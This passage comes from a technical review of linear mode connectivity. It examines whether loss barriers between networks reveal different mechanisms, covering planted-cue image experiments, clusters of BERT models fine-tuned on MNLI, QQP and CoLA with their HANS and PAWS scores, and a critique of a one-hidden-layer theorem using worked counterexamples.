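where ε is the learning rate, N the number of training images and B the batch size. For their CIFAR-10 ResNets, g is 0.001 × (25,000/32 − 1), or about 0.8. Lubana and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256, which gives 0.1 × (50,000/256 − 1), or about 19. The comparison is rough, because the formula leaves out momentum and Lubana and colleagues lowered the learning rate during training. Still, a barrier seems likely under their settings with or without a cue.

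Sharing the early part of training makes barriers less likely. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated an experiment in which ResNets shared the first part of training and then continued on separately shuffled data. Straight low-loss paths joined the final networks once the shared period was long enough, and it did not have to be a large part of training. A cleaner test of the planted cue might therefore start from one partly trained network and continue training it separately on images with the cue and images without it. Lubana and colleagues' comparison of pretrained and fine-tuned networks comes closer to this design.

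### Natural cues and larger models

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the four-path experiment with natural cues, such as texture and shape or background and object, or with large vision models. Lubana and colleagues left natural settings for future work and suggested using image generators to make the counterfactual datasets.

The face experiment by Scimeca and colleagues comes closest to a test with natural cues. Ethnicity and gender are real properties of the photographs, although the researchers chose faces so that the two would coincide. The results support the claim that a curved path can join networks with different mechanisms. Scimeca and colleagues don't describe testing the straight line between the networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether natural cues produce barriers. It does show that such cues are hard to control. When age, gender and ethnicity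 all predicted the label, none of them fully explained the networks' accuracy, which suggests that the networks had found another shortcut that nobody had labeled.

Hepburn and colleagues tested a natural difference in the input but did not test the networks' mechanisms. They trained pairs of VGG-like networks on satellite images of the same places, using a different wavelength of light for each network in a pair. The loss barriers were very small or close to zero, but precision could fall by up to 15% along the line between the networks, and it fell more when the wavelengths were further apart. In another experiment, accuracy fell by about 16% along a line with no barrier in the test loss, which they attribute to overfitting. Any repetition with natural images should therefore measure accuracy as well as loss, as Lubana and colleagues did.

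Suitable datasets already exist. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) uses Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, in which the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. It also adds coloured borders to images as a planted cue, then tests networks on images with correct borders, images without borders, and plain grey images with borders. These tests are similar to Lubana and colleagues', but the paper does not study paths between networks.

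Larger models differ in natural mechanisms too. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 models on pairs of images that arrange the same local pieces to depict different objects. The models varied widely in how well they recognized both arrangements, and some transformers trained without labels or with text did best. Most of these models cannot be joined by a path because their architectures differ. A suitable pair would be two copies of one large model, trained so that one relies on the overall arrangement and the other on local texture.

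## Do barriers separate text classifiers that generalize differently?

The image classifiers with and without a planted cue learned from different photographs, and that difference alone could have produced a barrier. Text classifiers allow a cleaner comparison, because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights on the same sentences can get nearly identical scores on ordinary test data and still treat unfamiliar sentences very differently. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined whether loss barriers separate such models.

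They used BERT, a transformer pretrained on English text, with one extra layer on top. This layer, the classification head, turns BERT's output into a label. Each run fine-tuned the whole network, and runs on the same task differed only in the random seed. There were three tasks:

- MNLI (100 models): does one sentence follow from another?
- QQP (100 models): do two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing?
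- CoLA (48 models): is a sentence grammatical? "Betsy buttered the toast" is, but "Betsy buttered at the toast" isn't.

The seed determined the order of the training examples and, for MNLI and QQP, the head's initial weights. In experiments, Neyshabur and colleagues had found no barrier between image classifiers fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. Some researchers still treat this finding as a general rule, and *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) presents it as a theorem.

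### Test sentences that expose shortcuts

A model can do well on MNLI with little use of grammar, because the second sentence in a pair usually follows from the first if all its words also appear there. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this rule and 261 that break it. They built a test set called HANS to detect models that rely on the rule, which they call the lexical overlap heuristic, or on two narrower versions of it.

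| Heuristic | What the model assumes | First sentence | Second sentence (does not follow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Anything built from the same words follows | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words follows | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit follows | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

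HANS contains 1,000 pairs from each of 30 templates. The heuristics give the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. The HANS scores below are for pairs where the heuristic is wrong, and guessing would score 50%.

The 100 MNLI models came from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's validation set, but their HANS scores ranged from 5% to 55% on lexical overlap pairs and from 0% to 66% on pairs that swap subject and object. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many local minima that training is equally likely to find.

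PAWS plays the same role for QQP. Zhang, Baldridge and He (*PAWS*, 2019) rearranged the words of real questions, used a language model to keep only fluent results, and asked people whether the meaning had changed. One pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" A BERT model trained on QQP alone classified over 90% of QQP pairs correctly but only 33% of PAWS pairs from the same source. CoLA's diagnostic sentences come from different linguistics papers than its training sentences.

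None of these is a counterfactual dataset in Lubana and colleagues' sense, because nobody took a training example and reset one attribute. HANS sentences are short and formulaic, so they differ from MNLI sentences in several ways at once. However, the models make the errors we would expect if they used the heuristics. They are nearly always right when a heuristic gives the correct answer, so the unfamiliar style alone doesn't explain their low scores on the other pairs.

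### Barriers on the ordinary validation data

Juneja and colleagues first took the five MNLI models with the highest HANS lexical overlap scores and the five with the lowest. They measured the loss at eleven points on the line between each pair, using 512 MNLI validation examples. Pairs from the same group had no barrier between them, while mixed pairs tended to have a large one. The loss on HANS did not spike along the lines between mixed pairs.

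Reordered neurons probably don't explain the barriers. When Juneja and colleagues applied Ainsworth and colleagues' alignment methods to the neurons within each attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between words), the best match left every neuron where it was, which makes sense for models that started from the same weights. But transformers' weights can also differ in other ways that don't affect their function, which this check doesn't cover. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) accounted for more of these differences and found straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained GPT-2 models. Their method would be worth applying to the BERT models, although fine-tuning seems less likely than independent pretraining to introduce such differences.

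### The convexity gap

The ordinary barrier compares the loss on the line only with the losses at its two ends. It can miss a hump if the loss first falls below those values. This is a practical problem, because a network partway between two fine-tuned models can have a lower validation loss than either of them. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any sub-segment of the line:

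CG(A, B) = max over all points P and Q on the line from A to B of barrier(P, Q).

Suppose the loss along a line takes these values:

| t | Loss | Weighted average of the losses at t = 0 and t = 1 | Weighted average of the losses at t = 0.25 and t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.495 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.485 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | – |

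The loss never rises above the third column, so the ordinary barrier is zero. But the sub-segment from t = 0.25 to t = 0.75 has a barrier of 0.46 − 0.37 = 0.09. No sub-segment has a larger one, so the convexity gap is 0.09. The gap can't be smaller than the ordinary barrier, since the whole line counts as a sub-segment. The gap is zero only if the loss curve is convex.

The same idea gives a definition of a basin. A convex region of weight space is an ε-convex basin if, for any networks w₁, …, wₙ in it and any non-negative weights α₁, …, αₙ that sum to 1,

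L(Σ αₖwₖ) ≤ ε + Σ αₖL(wₖ).

Every pair of networks in such a basin has a convexity gap of at most ε, but a set of networks can meet this condition for every pair without lying in such a basin. When Juneja and colleagues mapped the loss on planes through three networks, they found a small bump in the loss in the middle even when all three came from the same group.

### Sorting the models

They next computed the convexity gap for all 4,950 pairs of MNLI models and treated it as a distance. Spectral clustering turned these distances into coordinates that put models with small gaps between them close together, then divided the models into two clusters. The clustering did not use the diagnostic sets. The table gives each cluster's average scores. On CoLA, the smaller cluster contains only one model.

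| Test | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI validation | accuracy | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| HANS lexical overlap | accuracy | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| QQP validation | F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS | F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, same papers | Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, other papers | Matthews correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

F1 combines the share of duplicates that a model finds with the share of its predicted duplicates that are real. The Matthews correlation is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

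In the MNLI experiment, the smaller cluster has 12 models, and the best of them scored only about 16% on HANS lexical overlap. Membership in the larger cluster predicts a model's score less well, because scores there have a standard deviation of 11 points. Juneja and colleagues call high scorers "generalizing" models and low scorers "heuristic" models, but these labels are relative, since even the larger cluster's average of 30% is well below chance.

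Clustering by the convexity gap predicted HANS scores better than clustering by the ordinary barrier. With the ordinary barrier, a model's position relative to the two clusters had a correlation of −0.49 with its HANS score. With the convexity gap, the correlation was −0.65 when calculated from only 256 examples, and stronger with the full 512. The sharpness of a minimum, meaning how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly, was a much poorer predictor.

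The clusters also help explain why other researchers found few barriers. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* reported in 2022 that linear connectivity between fully fine-tuned models was generally good across different data orders and initializations, and worse for adapters, which train only a small set of added weights. If 12 of 100 models form a separate cluster, only 21% of random pairs contain one model from each cluster. On CoLA the figure is 4%, so a study that tests only a few pairs could easily miss the barriers.

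### Different strategies or just worse models?

The smaller MNLI cluster is also slightly worse at MNLI itself, so the clusters might simply separate better models from worse ones. Juneja and colleagues respond that HANS separates the clusters more cleanly than MNLI does. The best model in the smaller cluster is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on HANS and 1.0 below it on MNLI. But the difference between the two clusters' averages is larger on MNLI (2.5 standard deviations) than on HANS (1.9), so these numbers don't settle the matter.

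Scores on the constituent pairs in HANS are better evidence that the clusters differ in more than quality. Models in the smaller cluster tend to do better on these pairs, and across all 100 models, higher scores on them go with lower scores on MNLI. If the models differed only in general quality, the two scores should rise together. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the larger cluster use syntax and make mistakes that depend on it, such as assuming that any complete clause is true, while models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

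The second half of that description may be too simple. Every word of "The artist slept" also appears in "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so a model that relied only on word overlap would fail on this example too. The models in the smaller cluster must also be using something else, perhaps a learned association between words like "if" and the answer "does not follow".

On QQP, the objection about quality is more serious. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that a model's score on QQP itself predicts its cluster better than its PAWS score does. The clusters' average scores differ by seven standard deviations on QQP and by 2.4 on PAWS. PAWS scores are also very low in both clusters. About 31% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions are duplicates, so a model that labeled them all duplicates would get an F1 of about 0.48, slightly higher than either cluster. The two QQP clusters therefore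 seem real, but PAWS provides little evidence that their models use different strategies. Juneja and colleagues suggest that some other, unidentified difference may describe the clusters better.

They measured both the ordinary scores and the convexity gaps on the validation sets, because the labels of the official test sets are not public. Quirks of one set of examples could affect both measurements, and such quirks can account for most of a small difference between seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT on a small paraphrase dataset, where test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation on unlimited fresh data was only 0.21. But gaps in the training loss also predicted HANS scores, so the MNLI result does not depend on the validation set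 alone.

CoLA avoids the problem of quality, since the outlier is average on sentences from the familiar papers and the best of all 48 models on sentences from other papers. If a model's position in weight space had nothing to do with its score, the outlier would have come first by luck about one time in 48. Coming last would presumably have been just as interesting, and the chance of coming either first or last is about one in 24. This result is suggestive, but it comes from only one model. Juneja and colleagues also chose the training script for CoLA because it produced more pronounced barriers than the one they used for the other tasks.

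### Is it the barrier or the distance?

Clusters based on the distance between models' weights predict behaviour about as well as clusters based on the convexity gap. This is a problem for the claim that barriers reveal strategies. Perhaps models with different strategies have moved further apart, and the barriers exist because the loss tends to rise higher along longer lines. Distance also takes less computation and doesn't require any data.

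Juneja and colleagues consider an extreme version of this idea, in which all the models sit around the edge of one symmetrical hill and the barrier height between two models depends only on the distance between them. They found that the convexity gap relates to distance differently for pairs within a cluster than for pairs in different clusters, which counts against a single hill. But the two kinds of pair were not sharply divided.

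Later evidence also suggests that distance does not generally determine the barrier. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. The final barrier had a strong positive correlation with the final distance for small image classifiers, but little or no correlation with it for fine-tuned language models, including BERT. They did not compare the models' strategies, so it is still unclear whether the barrier or the distance is more closely related to behaviour. Juneja and colleagues raise the possibility that basins force models apart and that the distance then matters most for how they generalize.

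### Clusters harden as training continues

Juneja and colleagues compared the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning to test whether those in the smaller cluster just needed more training. Some low-scoring models near the boundary drifted toward the larger cluster, but models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. This suggests that the clusters are separate basins that can trap a training run. It also means a model's final behaviour might be predictable early, though for QQP that behaviour is measured by the PAWS score, which is hard to interpret.

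A curved path can still get around the barrier. Using Garipov and colleagues' methods, Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between a high-scoring and a low-scoring MNLI model along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant. The loss on HANS lexical overlap rose to peaks along these paths. Along the straight lines, the MNLI loss had a hump, but the HANS loss had no matching spike.

Juneja and colleagues infer that the low-loss region contains many heuristic models and that training still finds models that generalize. But they searched for the path using only MNLI, so the networks along it may not be typical of the region, as with the curves between image classifiers.

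### Barriers without clusters, and scores without barriers

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer with a slightly different procedure. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned a set of RoBERTa models on MNLI and found convexity gaps about as large as BERT's, but no clear clusters. The models also did much better than BERT on HANS lexical overlap. The lack of clusters is probably the paper's most important negative result, because it shows that a barrier between two fine-tuned text classifiers is not enough to conclude that they belong to groups with different strategies. That conclusion requires finding clusters across many models, and there may be none.

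Juneja and colleagues take the RoBERTa result as a sign that BERT could have benefited from more pretraining. But when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers on two tasks similar to MNLI. They saw a similar trend in a larger model trained on maths problems. More pretraining may improve how models generalize, but it does not reliably remove barriers.

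Changing how fine-tuning begins can shrink the barriers. A new classification head starts with random weights, and the training signal reaches BERT through the head, so two random heads initially push the pretrained weights in different directions. Juneja and colleagues tried training the head alone before fine-tuning the whole network. With BERT frozen, this first stage is a convex problem, so every run should produce nearly the same head.

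The convexity gaps became much smaller, and the strong clusters disappeared apart from a slight outlier. The random head can't be the whole explanation, because the CoLA runs differed only in the order of the examples. The distribution of HANS scores shifted only slightly, so much of the variation in behaviour seems to have remained without the large barriers. The RoBERTa models had the barriers but not the clusters. Both results suggest that the link between barriers and strategies in BERT depends on how the models were pretrained and fine-tuned.

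### What differs inside the models

Because the models share a starting point, researchers can test which layers account for the difference. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 MNLI models on HANS lexical overlap. They joined the first layers of one model to the remaining layers of another, with no adjustment in between, and measured accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples.

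Accuracy hardly changed if the switch came early. If it came after about three quarters of the layers, accuracy fell significantly when one model was from the top ten and the other from the bottom ten, but hardly at all when both were from the same group. So the two kinds of model share most of their early processing and diverge near the end. Like the barriers, this difference shows up on MNLI data alone, so the groups are less likely to be an artefact of measuring barriers. However, Brown and colleagues did not try to sort the models without knowing their HANS scores.

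The strategies may differ less than the word "basin" suggests. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) removed attention heads from a single BERT model trained on MNLI. They ran the pruning with 12 random seeds, each time looking for a smaller network that behaved like the original on MNLI. With half of the components removed, the networks were within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI but varied greatly on HANS, ranging from 4% to 50% on one type of constituent pair.

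Nine attention heads appeared in all of the pruned networks, including those that failed HANS almost completely. If the model contained two separate strategies, the networks that generalized should have had different parts from those that didn't. Four of the nine heads connect words that occur in both sentences. Removing three of the nine from the full model lowered its accuracy on subject-object swaps from 86.7% to 3.6%, but lowered its MNLI accuracy only from 83.3% to 80.4%. The model apparently generalizes by adding components that use the output of the overlap detectors, rather than by replacing them.

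Bhaskar and colleagues saw a similar pattern in RoBERTa and GPT-2. They did not compare models from the two clusters. If their account applies to those models, a low-scoring model may have the overlap detectors but not enough of the later parts that correct them. That would fit Brown and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of model diverge in the later layers. The two kinds would still have different mechanisms by the behavioural definition, even though they share much of their internal computation.

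### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

All 100 MNLI models began from one pretrained BERT, and McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if the pretraining were repeated too. *PolyPythias* (2025), a later study that did repeat pretraining, reports that performance on standard tasks is largely stable across seeds in 50 runs of small language models. Models with similar scores can still make different predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models with different seeds assign to the next word. The models first became more alike and then diverged sharply, and only the larger ones slowly became more alike again.

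Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, followed such differences through fine-tuning. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities formed two groups, the Americas and the rest of the world. They then fine-tuned the models to calculate an angle from four cities in the same group, and tested generalization on cities from both groups.

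The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the test ranged from 7% to 50%. Accuracy on the fine-tuning task was a poor guide to test accuracy, much as MNLI scores had been a poor guide to HANS scores. Yang and Park repeated the fine-tuning of seven models with 14 seeds each. The seed made much less difference than the pretraining had, except in models near the boundary between good and bad generalization, where it mattered a good deal.

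This might explain why BERT and RoBERTa behaved differently. BERT could be a boundary case for HANS lexical overlap, where the order of the examples determines how a run generalizes, while RoBERTa may be good enough that most runs generalize the same way. This is speculation, since Yang and Park worked mainly in an artificial world and did not study HANS. They did find that accuracy on two-step questions varied between pretraining seeds in two Pythia language models, from 21% to 32% in the smaller model and from 30% to 54% in the larger one.

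*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports an even sharper division among small models trained on addition. Each run either succeeded or failed on longer numbers, depending on its seed. The average score changed gradually with model size because it reflected the share of runs that succeeded.

Yang and Park also found that models whose weights changed less during fine-tuning tended to generalize better (correlation −0.40). This makes the distance objection harder to dismiss, because it links behaviour to movement in weight space without reference to barriers, which they did not measure. Their boundary models would be good for testing barriers, since many fine-tuning runs from one such model should include both successes and failures. If the convexity gap separated the successes from the failures better than distance did, that would be evidence that barriers carry information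 that distance does not.

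## Why would different mechanisms produce a barrier?

The experiments on images and text found that barriers sometimes accompany a difference in behaviour, but don't explain why. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two minimizers must be mechanistically dissimilar if there is a barrier between them that no architectural symmetry removes (Conjecture 1). Equivalently, two models with the same invariances should have no barrier on the straight line between them once their neurons are in a matching order.

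To support the conjecture, they analyse a network with a single hidden layer. The analysis shows how a mismatch between neurons creates a barrier, but its main theorem is a different statement from the conjecture.

### A small network and a measure of complexity

The network has N neurons, no biases and the output

f(x) = (1/N) · [relu(w₁·x) + … + relu(w_N·x)].

Training changes the incoming weights w₁, …, w_N, while every outgoing weight stays fixed at 1/N. The labels are 0 and 1, and a minimizer outputs exactly the right label for every training example.

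Each input is a list of numbers. A few of them are attributes that predict the label, and the rest are noise. An attribute's complexity K, a measure adapted from Shah and colleagues, is roughly the number of linear pieces needed to predict the label from it. At K = 4, the attribute takes values near −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 (up to scaling). The even values belong to class 1 and the odd ones to class 0, so the class changes four times along the number line. At K = 0, a single threshold separates the classes. A K = 0 attribute corresponds to the planted box in the image experiments, and a K = 4 attribute corresponds to the object in the photograph.

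### Why the same neurons must be active

Lemma 2 states that two such networks have the same active neurons on each input if the loss is zero everywhere on the straight line between them. A neuron is active when its incoming signal w·x is positive.

For one neuron and one input, let a be the neuron's incoming signal in network A and b its signal in network B. Along the line, the neuron outputs relu((1−t)a + tb). If a and b are both positive, the output is linear in t, and if both are negative, it is zero. If they have opposite signs, the output has a flat part and a sloping part that meet at a kink. In every case, the output is convex in t.

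Zero loss means that the total output on this input, which is a sum of N convex functions, stays constant along the line. Each function therefore equals a constant minus the sum of the others. That sum is convex, so each function is also concave. Only linear functions are both convex and concave, so none of the neurons can have a kink.

The same reasoning explains the barrier. If a = 3 and b = −1, the average of the neuron's two outputs is 1.5, but at the midpoint its signal and output are both 1. In general, when a neuron's two signals have opposite signs, its midpoint output is below the average by half the smaller magnitude. Because all the outgoing weights are positive, these shortfalls cannot cancel out. Examples labelled 1 get an output that is too low, while examples labelled 0 still get exactly 0. If two networks rely on different attributes and therefore activate different neurons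 on the same input, averaging their weights loses part of the output.

Conversely, if the same neurons in this network are active at both ends of the path on every input, the output is linear in t. Since the output is correct at both ends, it is also correct in between. Two networks with the same neurons in a different order don't meet this condition until the neurons of one are reordered to match the other, which is why permutation alignment matters here.

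### From attributes to neurons

The rest of the argument connects attributes to active neurons. Lemma 3 restates simplicity bias as the rule that gradient descent finds a network invariant to every predictive attribute except the simplest. Lubana and colleagues take this rule from earlier work and don't prove it for their network.

Morwani and colleagues prove a version of it for infinitely wide networks trained with cross-entropy loss. They assume that the features are independent given the label, that only one feature can separate the classes with a single threshold, and that training converges. The trained network then depends on that feature alone. It has just two kinds of neuron, and it uses biases and outgoing weights of opposite sign, both of which the small network rules out.

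Lemma 4 states that if two networks rely on attributes of different complexity, no reordering can match their active neurons. According to the proof, reading an attribute of complexity K takes 2K pieces, so each neuron is active on a random input with probability 1/(2K). Neurons from networks with different values of K are then active at different rates and can't match.

Theorem 1 combines the lemmas. If two minimizers rely on attributes of different complexity, no reordering of neurons makes them linearly mode connected.

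### Testing complexities 0 and 4

Lubana and colleagues tested this with networks of 512 neurons and 50,000 inputs of 128 numbers each. The inputs' attributes included one with K = 0 and one with K = 4. During training, they randomized either one attribute or neither. They then measured how much the test loss rose when they randomized each attribute. The table gives the rise as a multiple of the original loss, averaged over three seeds.

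| Predictive attributes in training | Rise when K = 4 is randomized | Rise when K = 0 is randomized |
|---|---|---|
| K = 0 only | 0 | 22.79 |
| K = 4 only | 26.31 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 18.84 |

The network trained with both attributes ignored the complex one, as simplicity bias predicts. It also had no barrier on the line to the network trained on K = 0 alone, even without reordering. Two K = 4 networks from different random starts connected after reordering, but the K = 0 and K = 4 networks did not.

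Here, pairs with the same mechanism went through the same alignment as pairs with different mechanisms, a control that the image experiments lacked. The result covers only two levels of complexity, but it agrees with both the conjecture and the theorem.

Lubana and colleagues also compared the share of neurons active in each network, which they treat as a distance between activation patterns. They write that two models at distance zero must be linearly connectable after reordering. However, two networks can have equal shares and still not be linearly connectable. For example, suppose two networks each have two neurons and output their sum, and the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both labelled 1. Network A has weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and network B has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both fit the data with exactly one active neuron per input. But A uses the same neuron for both inputs and B uses a different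 one for each, so the midpoint outputs 1 on one input and 0 on the other under either ordering.

### The theorem points the other way

According to the conjecture, a barrier between two networks implies that they use different mechanisms. The theorem covers part of the converse, that there is a barrier if the mechanisms differ in complexity. Neither statement implies the other, as this table of the possible cases shows.

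| | No barrier after reordering | Barrier after every reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism | allowed | excluded by the conjecture |
| Different mechanisms, same complexity | allowed | allowed |
| Different mechanisms, different complexity | excluded by the theorem | allowed |

The theorem and the conjecture are easy to mix up. Lubana and colleagues say that the theorem, together with an argument about attributes of equal complexity, verifies the conjecture in the simplified setting. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites them as having verified that mechanistically dissimilar models cannot be linearly connected, which is the theorem's direction without its restriction. Inferring from a barrier that two models work differently relies on the conjecture, and the theorem does not support that inference.

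A proof of the conjecture for the small network would have to show that two networks with the same invariances have the same active neurons after some reordering. This would imply that there is no barrier between them. None of the three lemmas about this network proves that claim, and it is false without further assumptions.

A three-neuron version of the |x| example shows why. Let

f(x) = ½[relu(w₁x) + relu(w₂x) + relu(w₃x)],

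with the inputs −1 and 1 both labelled 1. The weights (2, −1, −1) and (−2, 1, 1) both give |x| on every possible input, so no intervention of any kind can tell the two networks apart. But one network has a single positive weight and the other has two, so every ordering pairs a positive weight with a negative one somewhere. The best ordering of the second network is (1, −2, 1). The midpoint is then (1.5, −1.5, 0), which outputs 0.75 on both inputs and has a squared-error loss of 0.0625. Gradient descent can reach networks of either kind, depending on how many of the random starting weights are positive.

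Adding idle neurons removes this barrier. Suppose each network also has three neurons with weights of zero, with the neurons ordered so that each one is idle in at least one of the two networks. As a neuron's weights shrink from w to zero, it outputs exactly (1−t) · relu(w·x), so the output on the line is the weighted average of the two networks' outputs, and the loss stays at zero.

The conjecture is therefore plausible only for networks with enough spare width. Standard architectures may not have enough, since alignment did not remove the barrier between the standard-width ResNets that Ainsworth and colleagues tested.

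The conjecture's strength also depends on the list of interventions. With a short list, many pairs count as mechanistically similar, and the conjecture requires all of them to connect. If the list were empty, every pair would count as similar, so any two minimizers would have to connect after reordering, much as Entezari and colleagues conjectured for wide networks. A long list makes the conjecture easier to satisfy but harder to check.

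### Gaps in the proof

The theorem also fails as stated when networks have idle neurons. If two networks each leave half of their neurons at zero, the construction above connects them whatever attributes they use. The proof of Lemma 2 does not account for this because it counts a neuron that fades to exactly zero as inactive at that end, although the neuron's output has no kink. The lemma should state that no neuron has a positive signal at one end and a negative signal at the other. Lemma 4 would then need to exclude every ordering that avoids such conflicts, which is harder than excluding a perfect match.

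The activation probability in Lemma 4 is also doubtful. The formula 1/(2K) is undefined at K = 0, which is one of the two cases in the experiment. In that case, Lubana and colleagues report that all neurons learn to be always active for the attribute, which would be a probability of 1. At K = 4 the formula gives 1/8, but a neuron with no bias that uses only this attribute is active whenever the attribute has the right sign. The attribute's values are symmetric around zero, so with a little noise the neuron is active half the time.

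Lemma 2 also depends on all outgoing weights having the same sign. In ordinary networks the signs are mixed, so kinks can cancel. For example, two neurons with the same incoming weights v and outgoing weights of 1 and −1 cancel, so adding them to a network that fits the data doesn't change its output. If the other network differs only in that this pair has incoming weights −v, both neurons switch between active and inactive along the line, but they still cancel at every point and the loss stays at zero. Exact cancellation across a large dataset seems unlikely without such matched pairs. Approximate cancellation is easier to imagine in a wide network, where shortfalls from neurons with positive outgoing weights could partly offset those from neurons with negative ones.

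Keeping only the positive outgoing weights doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting network can't learn the complex attribute. Its output is convex in the input x as well as in the weights. At K = 4, the attribute values −1 and 1 belong to class 0, and the value 0 belongs to class 1. If the network correctly outputs 0 at −1 and 1, then with everything else held fixed, its output at 0 can't exceed the average of those two outputs, which is also 0. The network might use the noise to memorize a finite training set, but it can't determine the label from the attribute.

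The same conflict arises for every K above zero, since K must be even and these three values always occur. Taken literally, the theorem therefore applies to no pair of networks. The networks that Lubana and colleagues trained on the K = 4 attribute did learn it, judging by how steeply their loss rose when the attribute was randomized. These networks presumably had outgoing weights of both signs, so the experiment is better evidence about ordinary networks than the proof is.

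### Different mechanisms without a barrier

Even a repaired theorem would not cover mechanisms of equal complexity. Suppose the data contain only the input (1, 1), labelled 1, and the input (−1, −1), labelled 0, and the network is a single neuron relu(w·x). The weights w = (1, 0) fit both examples using only the first number in each input, and w = (0, 1) fits them using only the second. Every network on the line between them has weights (1−t, t), with t between 0 and 1, and outputs relu(1) = 1 on the first example and relu(−1) = 0 on the second. The loss is therefore zero everywhere on the line, and there is no barrier.

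The two ends nevertheless rely on different attributes. On the input (1, −1), the network at w = (1, 0) outputs 1 and the one at w = (0, 1) outputs 0. Along the line the output is relu(1 − 2t), which falls steadily to 0 at the midpoint and stays there. The mechanism changes while the loss on the original data stays flat, so a missing barrier can't establish that two mechanisms are the same. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which makes no claim about pairs without a barrier.

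Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such cases and give a more general one. Any two solutions of a linear system y = Wx can be joined by a straight line of solutions, whatever each relies on. They argue that this exception is not feasible in practice. SGD tends towards max-margin solutions, which separate the classes as widely as possible, so a network trained on several equally simple attributes should learn all of them. There would then be no reason to train another network on different data to learn one of those attributes.

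The single neuron partly supports this. When it starts from small positive weights, gradient descent on the two examples changes both weights by the same amount and ends near (½, ½), which uses both numbers equally. But if the second number is random during training, the only solution is (1, 0). Lubana and colleagues created their pairs of dissimilar networks in the same way, by training them on different data.

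The networks (½, ½) and (1, 0) disagree on the input (1, −1), yet there is no barrier between them on the original examples. So even if ordinary training always learned every equally simple attribute, pairs with different mechanisms and no barrier might not be rare. How often real networks form such pairs is an empirical question, and it matters when connectivity is used to test whether two networks share a mechanism.

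The appeal to max-margin solutions also needs care because "margin" has two meanings. Shah and colleagues measure it as the distance from an input to the decision boundary, and they found that SGD can produce classifiers that use few features and have small margins. Morwani and colleagues measure how far the output is on the correct side of zero when the size of the weights is limited. In their theorem, the network that maximizes this margin depends on a single feature, even when others would also suffice. The theorem concerns features of unequal complexity, so it doesn't refute the claim about equally simple ones, but it does show that a max-margin solution need not use every available attribute.

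### Later theory on connectivity and features

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) still describes theoretical understanding of linear mode connectivity as limited. Later results give more detail about when straight low-loss paths exist, but they are based on how the networks were trained or on their internal signals rather than on shared invariances.

Zhou and colleagues extended the idea of matching active neurons to deep networks. They found that when two networks have no barrier between them, averaging their weights usually produces a network whose features, in nearly every layer, point in almost the same direction as the average of the two networks' features. They saw this in fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets, whether the two networks had shared their early training or had trained independently and been aligned. The aligned ResNets were 32 times wider than standard.

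They proved that two conditions together are enough for this. One is that ReLU acts linearly on the two networks' incoming signals, which again means that no neuron has signals of opposite sign. The other is needed because deeper networks train their outgoing weights as well. If v stands for the outgoing weights and h for the activations that they multiply, then even with perfectly matched neurons the result at a point on the line differs from the weighted average of the ends by

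−t(1−t) · (v_A − v_B) · (h_A − h_B).

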